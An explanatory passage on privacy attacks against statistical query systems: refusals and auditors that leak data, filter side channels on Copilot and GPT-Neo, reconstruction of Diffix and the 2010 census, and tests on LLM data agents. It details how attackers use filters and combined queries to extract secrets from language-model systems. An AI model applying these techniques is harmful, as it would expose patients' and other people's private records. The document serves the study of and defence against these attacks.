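If a person appears in no permitted query, the answers would be the same whichever value their bit had. The attacker can then learn about that person only from general patterns in the data or from other sources. For example, if a hospital's annual report gives the total number of diabetic patients, and its chatbot gives the number among all patients except Mr. X, subtracting one from the other reveals whether Mr. X has diabetes.

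Two people who always appear together are also partly protected. If every permitted group contains either both A and B or neither, the attacker can learn at most how many of them have a 1. If the total is zero or two, the attacker learns both bits, which happens half of the time when the bits are coin tosses. If the total is one, the attacker can't tell which of them has the 1. A can always work out B's bit by subtracting their own from the total.

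A system can divide everyone into fixed blocks and answer only questions about whole blocks. According to Denning and colleagues, someone asking clever questions can then isolate a block but never an individual's record. Larger blocks help against members who know their own data, because in a block of ten, nine people would have to pool what they know to expose the tenth.

But a block still exposes its members when they all have the same value, which is common in many kinds of data. If a condition affects 1% of people independently, about 90% of blocks of ten will have a count of zero, which shows that nobody in them has it. That may be harmless, or even welcome. It is worse if the blocks follow a hospital's departments and all ten people in one block are being treated for addiction. The count is then ten, and anyone who knows that a neighbour is in that block can infer that the neighbour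 is being treated for addiction.

The blocks also have to stay the same for every question. If they group people by age, the system can't answer a question about women, because most blocks contain both women and men. If they combine age, sex and district, it still can't answer a question about occupation. Adding a single patient to a block can also expose that patient's bit, which is the difference between the answers to the same question asked before and after.

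### Limits on the number of answers

A system could instead answer any question but stop after a fixed number. An exact count for a group of up to *n* people has at most *n* + 1 possible values, so it carries at most log₂(*n* + 1) bits of information. For 1,000 people, that is just under 10 bits. If the 1,000 secret bits are coin tosses, reconstructing all of them requires 1,000 bits of information, and therefore at least 101 exact answers.

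Mathematicians call this the coin-weighing problem, in which the task is to find the counterfeits among *n* coins with an accurate scale. Each weighing gives the number of counterfeits in the chosen set. *Three tutorial lectures on entropy and counting* (Galvin, 2014) explains why the true minimum is higher when the questions are fixed in advance. The counts are not spread evenly over the possible values. With 1,000 coin tosses, the total is nearly always within 50 of 500, so it carries only about six bits. This raises the minimum to about 166 answers. For large *n*, the minimum approaches 2*n*/log₂ *n*, and known sets of questions come close to it. A cap therefore has to be far below the number of people in the database to rule out full reconstruction from exact answers.

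The limit on answers has to be lower still if the secret is rare. *Optimal schemes for combinatorial query problems with integer feedback* (2022) discusses a version of the puzzle in which the number of counterfeits is known beforehand. Suppose the attacker knows that exactly 10 of the 1,000 people have a certain disease. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten patients, so identifying the right one takes about 78 bits of information. Each answer is a count between 0 and 10, which carries at most 3.5 bits. The arithmetic therefore rules out full reconstruction only if the system gives fewer than 23 answers.

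None of this protects any particular person, because two answers are enough to expose C in the six-person example. The cap limits only how many people an attacker can expose. With 100 answers, an attacker can start with a large group and add one person at a time, exposing 99 people of their choice.

Caps on the number of answers work much better when combined with noise, since fewer answers require less noise. Dwork and Nissim, in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, pointed out that a cap well below the number of records becomes realistic as databases grow. The operator of a database of 100 million people could answer 10,000 questions with errors of around 100 people, which hardly matter in national statistics. But the cap would have to apply to all users together, because if each user had a separate cap, people could share their answers or open several accounts.

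### What a safe rule gives up

When answers are exact, a refusal rule can stop an attacker from determining anyone's value only if, for each person, there is another possible database in which that person's value is different but every permitted answer is the same. That database must also be consistent with whatever the attacker already knows.

When the secrets are amounts that could be anything, such as salaries, some rules meet this condition against an attacker who knows none of the amounts. *A combinatorial problem in database security* gives an example. If a company lists its employees by age, it can safely give the total salary for any run of consecutive employees with an even number of people in it. Raising the first salary on the list by £100, lowering the second by £100, raising the third, and so on would leave every permitted total unchanged, so the totals can't determine anyone's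 salary. The company has to refuse only about half of all questions about consecutive employees, and the paper proves that it couldn't safely answer any larger set of them.

If users can ask about any group, the system must refuse far more questions. Ahlswede and Aydinian, in *On Security of Statistical Databases*, give the maximum number of groups for which a system can reveal exact totals without exposing any individual's amount. For 10,000 people, it is about 0.8% of all possible groups. The only way to reach this maximum is to divide everyone into two equal halves and permit only groups with the same number of people from each half. The system could then give the total salary of the women only if they were split equally between the halves. The share is larger if all groups must be the same size. For groups of exactly 100 people, it is about 37%, but the permitted groups are just as arbitrary.

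Anyone who knows one salary can defeat both the even-run rule and the two-halves rule. An employee can subtract their own salary from the total for themselves and the next person on the list to get that person's salary, then repeat this down the list until they know everyone's.

Yes-or-no secrets are harder to protect, because a second database is less likely to fit the same answers. Suppose that a system reveals only the counts for ABD, ACD and BCD. If the secrets were salaries, these three totals would not determine anyone's salary, since raising A's, B's and C's by £1,000 each and lowering D's by £2,000 would leave the totals unchanged. But a bit cannot change by two, so the three counts always determine all four bits. If the counts are 2, 1 and 2, the difference between the first two shows that B has a 1 and C has a 0. The third count then gives D a 1, and the first gives A a 0. Designers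 can't easily test for such cases, because deciding whether a set of exact counts gives away anyone's bit is coNP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast for all large databases.

No rule based on the question alone can protect everyone's bit in every possible database, unless it refuses every question. If the system gives an exact count for even one group, and everyone in that group has diabetes, the count equals the group's size and reveals every member's diagnosis. The designer can accept this risk, add noise to the answers, or have the system check the secret data before deciding whether to answer.

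## Does a refusal itself give information away?

A refusal gives information away if the secret data affects whether the system refuses. Suppose a hospital divides its patients into blocks of ten and lets staff ask how many in each block are receiving treatment for addiction. To avoid exposing a whole block, the system refuses to answer if the true count is zero or ten. A refusal then shows that either all ten patients are receiving treatment or none are. If the block is a ward in the addiction clinic, staff can guess that all ten are.

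If the system refused every question about addiction, whatever the records contained, its refusals would reveal nothing about the patients. Bayes' rule makes the difference exact. Let *b* be someone's secret bit. After a refusal, an attacker should update the odds that *b* is 1 as follows:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\Pr[\text{refusal} \mid b = 1]}{\Pr[\text{refusal} \mid b = 0]}$$

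If the decision to refuse depends only on the question, a refusal is equally likely whether or not the person has the attribute being asked about, so the attacker's odds stay the same. If the two probabilities differ, the refusal is data-dependent and changes the odds. For example, suppose a system refuses 90% of questions about people with a certain diagnosis and 30% of questions about people without it. One refusal then triples the odds that the person has the diagnosis, which raises an attacker's estimate from 10% to 25%.

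Some common refusal rules are data-dependent. Suppose a system hides every count below five. An attacker who knows that four particular people have diabetes asks how many people in a group made up of those four and Mr. X have it. If Mr. X has diabetes, the system answers "five". If he doesn't, the true count is four and the system refuses, which reveals that he doesn't have it.

### Query auditing

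In query auditing, a system checks whether an answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal someone's private information. Nabar, Kenthapadi and colleagues (2008), in *A Survey of Query Auditing Techniques for Data Privacy*, informally describe auditing as checking whether past actions followed official policies. An offline auditor checks the log afterwards, so it can only detect a breach. An online auditor checks each question as it arrives, so it can prevent a breach by refusing to answer.

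The standard example involves three people, *a*, *b* and *c*, with secret bonuses, some of which may be equal. A user asks for the highest of the three, gets the answer 9, and then asks for the highest of *a* and *b*. If the true answer is 9, the system can safely give it, because the user still can't tell who has the 9. If the true answer is 7, giving it would show that *c* has the 9, so the auditor refuses. But the auditor refuses only when *c* alone has the 9, so the refusal also reveals *c*'s bonus and withholds only the 7.

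An attacker can do this on a large scale by dividing a database into groups of three. For each group, the attacker asks for the highest value, then for the highest value in each pair. The auditor refuses when the pair leaves out the person with the highest value. In a database of 9,000 salaries, at most 12,000 questions reveal 3,000 people's exact salaries, if no group has a tie for the highest salary. The auditor's answers alone would not have exposed anyone.

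Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give two more examples, both from Nissim. In one, three numbers add up to 15 and the system refuses to give the highest. If the highest were above 5, several combinations would be possible and the system could have answered, so the refusal means that all three numbers are 5.

The other example uses values between 0 and 100, such as exam marks. The system must not let anyone narrow a mark down to a range of one point. It refuses to give the sum of the first two marks, which means that both are between 0 and 1 or both are between 99 and 100. It then reveals that the second and third marks add up to 50, which would have been harmless without the earlier refusal. Since the second mark can't be 99 or more, the first two must be between 0 and 1 and the third between 49 and 50.

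### Simulatable auditing

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) proposed a remedy in *Simulatable auditing*. Their auditor decides whether to answer a new question based only on that question, the earlier questions and the answers already given, not on the secret data itself. Users could do the same calculation and predict every refusal, so they learn nothing new from a refusal.

In the bonus example, this auditor checks every answer that is still possible given the earlier one, and refuses if any of them would expose someone. The highest of *a* and *b* might be below 9, which would expose *c*, so the auditor refuses whatever the actual values are.

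| Who has the 9 | Highest of *a* and *b* | Auditor that checks the true answer | Simulatable auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* or *b* | 9 | Answers | Refuses |
| Only *c* | Below 9 | Refuses, which exposes *c* | Refuses |

As a result, many refusals are unnecessary. If each of the three people is equally likely to have the highest bonus, two thirds of these refusals withhold a harmless answer. Similarly, once users know the sum of three numbers, the auditor can never give the highest, because the answer would reveal all three if they happened to be equal.

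How much this matters depends on the data. After giving the top salary among 100 employees, a simulatable auditor can give the top salary in any group that includes at least two of them and leaves out at least two. For sums of amounts that can take any value, simulatable auditing requires no extra refusals, because the choice of groups alone determines whether the totals expose someone. But for yes-or-no data, the auditor has to refuse every counting query, since any exact count might expose everyone in the group.

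Kenthapadi and colleagues therefore also considered a less absolute standard, under which a breach occurs only if the answers substantially change the probability that someone's value lies in a small range. This allows more answers, but the auditor must then make assumptions about how the data is distributed, and the guarantee depends on them.

*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* instead has the auditor work out what each refusal gives away and account for it in later decisions. Any such method must still refuse some harmless questions, because if the system refuses only when *c* has the 9, the first refusal exposes *c* and no later decision can undo that. A system can also randomise its refusals so that no single record has much effect on their probability.

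### Why yes-or-no data is hard to audit

An auditor that does look at yes-or-no records also faces a computational problem. It has to check whether its exact counts would reveal anyone's bit, and Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan (2003) proved in *Auditing Boolean attributes* that this check is coNP-complete. Having the true records isn't enough, because they are only one list of bits that fits the answers, and the auditor needs to know whether others fit too.

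*Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases* (Jonsson and Krokhin, 2008) shows that the difficulty arises even with groups of three people, exactly one of whom has a 1. Finding a list of bits that fits many such groups is a well-known NP-complete problem. This is a worst-case result, and software may solve many real cases quickly, but an online auditor needs a reliable decision for whatever questions users ask.

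Jonsson and Krokhin also study auditors that try to prevent a partial exposure, such as narrowing someone's salary to two of five bands. They prove that for some types of question, an auditor can quickly check whether the answers leave only one possible value, but has no known fast way to check whether they leave at most two.

Kleinberg and colleagues found a quicker test. It checks whether every person has a partner with the opposite bit who belongs to exactly the same queried groups. If so, nobody is exposed. Swapping the partners' bits would leave every answer unchanged, so the answers can't determine either bit. The auditor only has to compare the lists of groups people belong to, but it will refuse some questions that would have been safe.

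Refusals under this test also leak information. Suppose the first question asks how many of A and B have diabetes. The auditor answers "one" if their diagnoses differ and refuses if they are the same. Since A knows their own diagnosis, they learn B's either way.

### Refusals by language models

Most chatbots don't audit their past answers, but their refusals can also depend on the data. A filter that blocks requests for home addresses before they reach the model avoids this by deciding on the question alone, so it gives the same refusal whether the model has memorised the person's address or has no information about them.

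An output filter checks a draft answer that may depend on secret data. If the filter masks a phone number, the user can see that the draft contained one, although the model may have made it up. A user can also exploit the filter deliberately. For example, an office assistant might have access to a patient's file and a filter that blocks phone numbers and disease names. A user could ask the assistant to write an invented phone number if the patient has diabetes and "hello" if not. If the model complies, a blocked answer reveals the diagnosis.

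Refusal training is harder to classify, because the same weights that produce the refusal may also hold the personal data. A model might respond "I can't share that" about people whose details it has memorised and "I don't know" about everyone else. A refusal would then reveal that the model has memorised that person's details. The model's instructions wouldn't show whether this happens, so a tester would have to compare refusal rates for people whose data was in the training set with those for similar people whose data was not.

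### Filters that recognise training text

Some output filters compare the model's text with its training data and block any match. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, offered an optional filter of this kind to avoid reproducing existing code. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) showed that these filters can reveal what was in the training data.

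If a filter blocks every passage that appears in the training data, then any passage the system writes was not in the data. It is harder to show that a passage was in the data, because the model may write something else when other words are more likely. If users can switch the filter off, an attacker can find a prompt that makes the model write the passage, then repeat the prompt with the filter on. If the result is different, the filter recognised the passage.

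If the filter is always on, an attacker can repeat the passage many times in the prompt and stop just before the end of the last copy. Any capable model would continue the pattern, so if the expected ending doesn't appear, the filter has almost certainly removed it. This works even though the filter substitutes the next most likely word instead of showing a refusal message.

Debenedetti and colleagues tried this approach on Copilot with code added to the software project tqdm at different dates. With the filter on, Copilot could write all the sampled code added after October 2021, but not all of the older code. They concluded that GitHub had last collected training data around then.

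In another experiment, they built their own filter for GPT-Neo, a family of small open models. They added 1,000 secret cryptographic keys to the filter's list, none of which were in the models' training data. The attacker started from the standard line at the top of a key file and tried possible continuations piece by piece, keeping those that the filter blocked. This recovered about 90% of the keys, using an average of around 340,000 queries per key. The success rate was nearly the same for models with 125 million and 2.7 billion weights, as expected if the keys came from the filter.

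A phone number would be a much easier target than a key. An attacker who knew the exact text before a ten-digit number could find the number in at most 100 guesses, if the model wrote one digit at a time and the attacker had a reliable test for each guess. The attack works only on filters that hold a list of the protected text. A filter that blocks anything in the format of a phone number contains no real numbers to extract. Debenedetti and colleagues knew of no widely deployed filter other than Copilot's that checked output against a whole training set.

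Training the model with differential privacy would not prevent this attack, because the filter uses the original data again after training, and the guarantee doesn't cover that use.

Debenedetti and colleagues showed a similar failure in software that removes near-duplicate images before training. An attacker can add 256 images that each resemble a target image but not one another. If the target is in the dataset, the software removes nearly all 256, so one person's image affects hundreds of others. When the training method guaranteed an ε of 1, the whole system had an ε of at least 7.5. These values correspond to factors of about 2.7 and 1,800 in the definition.

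### Refusals that reveal other users' questions

A refusal can also expose the people who ask questions. Some security filters compare each query with those from all users, because an attacker might spread an attack over several accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a published filter for image classifiers that rejects any image resembling an earlier one. They submitted 1,000 images that simulated users had already sent and 1,000 that nobody had sent. From the filter's rejections, they correctly determined whether each image had been sent before.

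Query auditing has the same problem when it covers several users. The auditor has to combine everyone's questions because users can share their answers, so its decisions depend on questions that the current user hasn't seen. If a company's auditor unexpectedly refuses to give the total salary of a small team, a manager might conclude that someone else has asked about nearly the same people. Simulatable auditing avoids this only if all users can see the shared history of questions and answers, or if the auditor treats each user separately and accepts that they may collude.

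### The names ChatGPT would not write

People can draw inferences from a visible block, as they could in late 2024 when ChatGPT was unable to write certain names, including "David Mayer" and those of two law professors. The block was easy to notice because the chatbot answered "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat, as *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (Cuthbertson, 2024) reported.

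The block appeared to depend only on the name, so it revealed who was on the list but nothing about what the model had learned about them. That is harmless if the list is arbitrary, but not if people get onto it by making a complaint or privacy request they would rather keep private. The TechCrunch report quoted by Mind Matters suggested that each of the people named might have formally asked for limits on information about them online.

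Others tested possible explanations. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, The New York Times had cited work by both professors in its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. But the names of other authors cited there didn't trigger the error, and neither did the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation. Anyone could run such tests because the block worked the same way every time and produced an unmistakable error message.

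Some of these inferences were wrong. Many users suspected that David Mayer de Rothschild had asked OpenAI to remove his name. He told The Guardian that he had not, and that he had never been in contact with ChatGPT, ZME Science reported. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. ChatGPT would still readily discuss him as "David de Rothschild". The block gave him no privacy and drew public attention to him.

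## Has reconstruction worked against real statistical systems?

Reconstruction has worked against at least two real systems. These are Diffix, a commercial product that let analysts query a private database but restricted their queries, and the tables the US Census Bureau published from the 2010 census. Diffix's developers confirmed the main attack and changed the product, while critics still dispute how much an attacker would gain from the census tables. Both systems gave exact or nearly exact counts from structured tables, the setting Dinur and Nissim's theorems describe, so they don't show what would happen with vaguer answers, such as those a chatbot might give from memory.

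### How Diffix restricted its answers

The startup Aircloak worked with the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems to develop Diffix, a program that sits between an analyst and a database. Its designers wanted to allow unlimited questions with very little noise. Researchers have studied attacks on Diffix more than on any other real query system, according to *QueryCheetah* (2024).

*Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) describes the main defences of Diffix. Diffix accepts only part of SQL, the standard database query language. For example, it doesn't allow "or", and it limits the use of mathematical functions. It also withholds counts for very small groups. The cut-off varies randomly around four people, so a refusal reveals less than it would with a fixed limit.

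Finally, Diffix adds noise to each count. The same question always gets the same noise, so an attacker can't remove it by repeating the question and averaging the answers. *Diffix-Birch* (2018), the designers' description of the system, calls this "sticky layered noise" because each condition in a question adds another layer.

Diffix's noise layers block the simplest version of Dinur and Nissim's practical attack. To ask about a random half of *n* people, an attacker would have to list them, and Diffix treats each person on the list as a separate condition. The noise grows with the square root of the number of conditions, so it would be on the order of √*n*, about the level at which the attack stops working.

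### Turning permitted questions into random groups

From December 2017 to May 2018, Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks. Cohen and Nissim chose a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank. Their attacker knows the clients' ID numbers and wants to find out which loans have the status "C".

The attack used arithmetic on client ID numbers to describe random-looking groups with very few conditions. One question doubled each client's number, raised the result to the power 0.7, and counted the client only if the third digit after the decimal point was below five. Client 2000 gets 332.232 and counts, while client 2007 gets 333.045 and doesn't. That digit has nothing to do with the client's finances, so the rule picks out a fairly arbitrary half of the clients. Diffix treated the rule as one condition and added little noise.

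Cohen and Nissim produced 3,500 questions by varying the multiplier, the power, the position of the digit and the test applied to it. They asked all of them about one range of ID numbers at a time. The first range contained 73 loans, and Diffix's noise had a standard deviation of 4, about half of √73. A linear program then found the list of statuses that best fitted the answers, and all 73 were correct. The same method recovered every status in ranges with 110, 130 and 142 loans. The rule against small groups didn't prevent this, because the attack used large ones.

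These perfect scores come from a second analysis of the answers. During the competition, the attack got only 75% of the statuses right in the range with 142 loans. Cohen and Nissim traced the errors to Diffix, which apparently couldn't calculate large powers of large ID numbers precisely enough, so some answers covered different clients from the ones the attackers intended. Discarding the questions with larger powers raised the accuracy to 100%.

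The later analysis kept all 3,500 answers but dropped the assumption that no answer was off by more than 20 people. It also reached 100%, which fits the theorem that an attack can succeed even when a minority of answers are wildly wrong. Still, the attack works only if most answers cover exactly the people the attacker expects.

The attacker may not need a list of clients. In a simulation, Cohen and Nissim used the same kind of question to determine which of 100 possible ID numbers existed. They found 11 of the 12 real ones, with no false positives.

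### Repairs and further attacks

Aircloak responded by banning mathematical functions on columns that nearly identify individuals, such as the client number. Travis Dick, Matthew Joseph and Zachary Schutzman got around the ban in a second competition in 2020. They attacked a table of taxi rides in which the pickup latitude didn't count as identifying because many rows listed it as zero. But among about 450 rides of certain distances, every latitude was different, and the last four decimal places were practically random.

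The team used those digits in place of client numbers. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* reports that they worked out with over 95% accuracy whether passengers had paid by card or in cash. They also reconstructed social security numbers one digit at a time and got about 90% of them completely right. Both attacks used arithmetic inside rounding functions, which Aircloak then banned.

Another attack exploited the noise itself, part of which depended on who was in the group. *When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who knows several facts about a target and wants to learn one more, such as whether he has a high income. The attacker asks how many high earners match some of those facts, asks again with a condition that excludes the target, and then repeats both questions with various redundant conditions, such as "age is not 15" in a database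 of adults.

If the target isn't a high earner, both questions cover the same people. Each redundant condition then changes the noise in both answers by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. If he is a high earner, the groups differ by one person and the difference keeps changing. The noise therefore reveals whether he is a high earner, much as a data-dependent refusal would.

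Gadotti and colleagues tested this attack on their own copy of Diffix's mechanism with four datasets. They correctly inferred the secret for 87% to 97% of the people they targeted, depending on the dataset, using a median of 304 questions per person. A shorter version could target only 55% of people, but it was right 91.7% of the time with at most 32 questions each, so only a very low cap on questions would have stopped it. Aircloak had dismissed an earlier form of the attack because real data rarely met its assumptions. The later form includes a check of whether its assumptions hold.

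Error messages and response times also leaked data. A database may skip part of a calculation depending on what a record contains, so an attacker can write a query that fails only if a certain person has a certain value. *Side-channel attacks on query-based data anonymization* reports that such attacks could perfectly reconstruct millions of records. The attacks worked on Diffix and on a differentially private system with an ε below 1, whose guarantee covered its answers but not its error messages or timing. A later version of Diffix blocked them.

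*QuerySnout* (2022) describes a program that searches for attacks automatically, so finding them no longer requires much ingenuity. The attacks it finds match or beat the earlier manual attacks on Diffix.

Diffix's designers eventually removed most of its features. *Diffix Elm* (Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that only counts people by the values in chosen columns, which can be made coarser in a few fixed ways. In the mode for untrusted users, an analyst can group people by the first few characters of an ID but not by characters from the middle, which leaves few random-looking groups to query.

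The designers tested linear reconstruction on groups of 10 to 100 people. On a scale where 0 means no better than prior knowledge and 1 means perfect, the attack never scored above 0.2, even when the attacker already knew half of the secret values. But some attacks were very effective in the mode for trusted analysts, who can choose groups using characters from anywhere in the ID. The noise worked the same way in both modes, so the tighter limits on choosing groups stopped the attack.

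The designers ran these tests themselves and covered only known attacks. The restrictions also limited the kinds of question analysts could ask. Francis and colleagues write that even earlier versions, which allowed far more kinds, were hard for analysts to use and never became widespread.

### Rebuilding the 2010 census

An attacker can't choose which statistics the Census Bureau releases, but the Bureau published more than 150 billion of them about 308.7 million people. Many describe single census blocks, small areas that can have just one resident. Before calculating the tables, the Bureau swapped some households' records between locations, but it published exact counts from the swapped file.

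It treated that file as confidential. When it released individual records, it included only a 10% sample and named no area with fewer than 100,000 people. The tables had no such limits because statisticians assumed that combining people into totals protected them enough.

Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption for the Bureau in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. They used 34 of the 180 sets of tables, which contain about 16 independent statistics per person. In one block in Yankton, South Dakota, one table shows a single White resident, another shows a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he isn't Hispanic. Together they give a record that no single table contains. For larger blocks, optimisation software searched for a list of people that matched every table.

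The reconstructed records matched the original census responses on block, sex, age band, race and ethnicity for 91.9% of people. A perfect copy of the swapped file would have matched for 96.4%, so the swapping had changed little. When matching required exact age, the rate was only 46.6%, because the block tables give most adults' ages in bands of several years.

### Putting names to the records

The reconstructed records contain no names. To add them, Abowd and colleagues searched a separate list of names, addresses and birth dates for people of the same sex and age in the same block. They counted a person as re-identified if the race and ethnicity in the linked record matched that person's real census response.

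Using commercial data from around 2010, the researchers linked 166.1 million people and were right about 68.5 million, or 41% of those linked. Using a list as accurate as the census itself, they linked 267.8 million and were right about 208.5 million, or 78% of those linked. An earlier version of the study had put the number of correct matches with the more accurate list at roughly 180 million, 58% of the population. John Abowd, then the Census Bureau's chief scientist, called those results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming", according to the blog post *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021).

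### Would guessing work just as well?

Ruggles and Van Riper (2022), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had not compared its results with guessing. Most blocks are fairly uniform, so someone who assigns every resident the block's most common race and ethnicity will be correct for 77.8% of people. Paul Francis, one of Diffix's designers, made a similar argument in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*. In his view, such guessing isn't an attack, because census data is supposed to allow these inferences.

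The Bureau's later figures support the critics on the national totals. With the accurate list of names, guessing was right about 205.1 million people, almost as many as reconstruction. With the commercial list, guessing was right about more people than reconstruction was, 76.3 million compared with 68.5 million. The totals therefore reveal very little about what reconstruction adds. If 97% of a county's residents are White, anyone can infer that a particular resident probably is too. As with Mary and the smoking study, the inference doesn't depend on whether she took part in the census.

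Abowd and colleagues reply that the test should focus on people for whom guessing fails. They picked out 3.4 million residents of blocks where only one set of records fits the published tables. Each was the only person of their sex and age band in their block and didn't belong to its most common racial and ethnic group. The table gives the share of linked people whose race and ethnicity each method got right, using the accurate list of names.

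| Method | Everyone | The 3.4 million |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction from the published tables | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| Guessing the block's most common group | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| Guessing in proportion to the block's groups | 66.3% | 20.2% |

For these people, the attack succeeds only because their own records are in the tables. There are far fewer of them than the headlines suggested. Of the 3.4 million, the attack linked 2.4 million and was correct for 2.3 million, less than 1% of the population. With the commercial list, it was correct for 560,000.

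A looser definition includes 23.8 million people who differed from their block's most common group and lived in blocks with fewer than 100 residents. Reconstruction was correct for more than half of those it linked, at least 32 percentage points better than proportional guessing.

It is also unclear how much harm revealing someone's race does, since neighbours often know it. Abowd and colleagues say they used race and ethnicity only as an example, and that other census tables could expose a same-sex marriage or an adopted child. That is plausible, since guessing a block's most common answer wouldn't help find such people, but they didn't test it.

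### Is there only one possible reconstruction?

In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) raised a different objection. He argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the published tables, and that each would attach different identities to the records. The Bureau had relied on just one. Muralidhar and Josep Domingo-Ferrer pursued this criticism in a 2023 article.

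Abowd and colleagues had begun to study this problem in early 2019 because of similar concerns. They calculated how much two reconstructions of the same block could differ while matching every table. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, the reconstructions could differ only in exact ages within a band. Nationwide, no reconstruction could differ from the swapped file in more than 20.1% of records. More tables would narrow the possibilities further. Just two of the 34 sets added 14.3 million people to those whose records the tables fully determine.

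Muralidhar's objection therefore fails for those 97 million people, but it still applies to exact ages and to many of the other 212 million, whose reconstructed records may be correct even if an attacker cannot prove it.

Ruggles has also argued that a real attacker would give up after discovering that most of the reconstructed data was wrong. This argument is less convincing now that an attacker can use the public tables alone to find the blocks with only one solution. Even in those blocks, the attacker can be certain only about the swapped file, which is one reason about 5% of the inferences about the most exposed group were wrong.

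Outsiders can check the uniqueness result, because the code and tables are public, but not the match rates, which require the confidential responses. Everyone who wrote the study was a Bureau employee or contractor at the time, and the results support the Bureau's decision to change its methods.

### Would withholding tables have protected people?

The Bureau had already tried something like refusal in the 1980 census, when it withheld figures about small groups. Abowd and colleagues applied those rules to the 2010 data and found that they would have removed up to 87.7% of the block-level tables that states use to draw voting districts. People with unusual characteristics would still have had no guaranteed protection, because an attacker can often calculate a missing figure from the totals around it. To prevent this, the Bureau would have had to withhold even more.

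Even when half of all households were swapped, the attack was still correct for 78% of the people it linked in the most exposed group. The differentially private method that the Bureau adopted for 2020, which adds noise to the counts, reduced accuracy to 22%. That is close to the 20% that an attacker could achieve by guessing in proportion to the groups in each block.

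## Does the result apply to a language model that answers questions from a database?

Dinur and Nissim's result applies to most data agents that give exact totals but refuse to show individual records. For example, a hospital might let its staff question a data agent about a table of 10,000 patients. The agent's instructions allow it to give counts and averages but never to reveal any patient's diagnosis. Whether an attacker can reconstruct the diagnoses depends on which counts the agent gives, as it did with Diffix.

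### Checking the theorem's premises

The theorem assumes that the records stay the same while the attacker asks questions. Hospital records change every day, but if the database keeps past entries, an attacker can ask every question about the same date. If it doesn't, a script can collect the answers before many records change, and the few changes act like small errors, which the attack tolerates.

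The attacker also needs to ask about many different groups. Users of a data agent describe groups in ordinary language and the model writes the query, so they can choose from far more groups than a fixed menu of reports would allow. The agent may accept arithmetic on patient ID numbers, which Aircloak had to restrict in Diffix. If it refuses such requests, it will probably still answer ordinary questions about combinations of age, district and treatment, which can be enough for the attack. This premise fails only if users must choose from a short list of prepared statistics.

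The database returns exact counts. The model may round them in its reply, but users can usually ask for the precise figure. A more serious error is that the model may misread a question and count a slightly different group. If the model shows its queries, the attacker can discard the answers to misread questions. If it doesn't, the attack can still succeed if well under a quarter of the answers are wrong. A model that made more mistakes would give patients some protection but be of little use to the hospital.

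Finally, the attacker needs enough answers. If the counts are exact, 10,000 well-chosen questions give one equation per patient, enough to work out every diagnosis. At ten seconds per answer, a script would finish in about 28 hours. It could be much faster, because a single request for a table by age, district and ward returns hundreds of counts.

Like any cap on answers, a limit on questions would have to cover all users and conversations together. Even a per-user limit can be hard to enforce. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, point out that many data agents connect to the database through one shared account, so the database has no record of which person asked.

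### Why checking each question separately fails

In Wang and colleagues' example of differencing, a user asks for the total tax paid in all regions, then for the total in all regions except North, where only one taxpayer lives.

Suppose a model checks each question for privacy risks before the agent answers it, but can't see earlier questions. A second question may be harmful only if someone has already asked the first. The model's input is the same either way, so it must make the same decision, either refusing the question when it's harmless or allowing it when it's harmful. A more capable model would have the same problem, because the earlier questions still wouldn't be in its input.

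Giving the model the whole conversation helps, but it would still lack the questions asked in other conversations and from other accounts. It would also need the number of taxpayers in North, which is one. That number comes from the data, so a refusal based on it could reveal it. If the secrets are yes-or-no facts, checking whether thousands of exact counts expose anyone is the auditing problem, which is coNP-complete.

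Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control instead. Software attaches a label such as "confidential" to each value, passes the label on to anything computed from that value, and stops labelled data from reaching people who shouldn't have it. In their survey, this is the only kind of safeguard that covers both leaks that build up over several steps and inferences across sessions. But the number of patients with diabetes is computed from confidential diagnoses, so it would carry the label too. To be useful, the hospital's agent would need an exception for totals, and that exception would make the attack possible again. Lahjouji and Colaco list keeping a privacy budget across a whole session as an open problem.

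### Tests on six data agents

Wang and colleagues tested 14 kinds of attack on four open-source data agents and two commercial ones, Google's BigQuery agent and Databricks Genie. They made 25 test cases for each kind of attack by applying five templates to five business databases. In one kind, the user asks a series of permitted questions and combines the answers to learn protected information. In another, the user gives the agent one broad task, and the agent itself plans the queries and combines the results.

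They also ran one of the open-source agents, DB-GPT, with four different language models. The table shows how often the two attacks succeeded.

| System | User asks each question | Agent plans the queries |
|---|---|---|
| DB-GPT with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 8% |
| DB-GPT with GPT-5.2 | 28% | 8% |
| DB-GPT with Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 4% |
| DB-GPT with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44% | 40% |
| BigQuery | 12% | 12% |
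| Databricks | 0% | 4% |

An attack counted as successful if it had any unauthorised effect, even one confined to a single response. A success could therefore mean that the agent revealed only one protected value, so the percentages don't show how much of a database an attacker could reconstruct. Some attacks may also have succeeded more simply, by exploiting the shared database account rather than combining answers.

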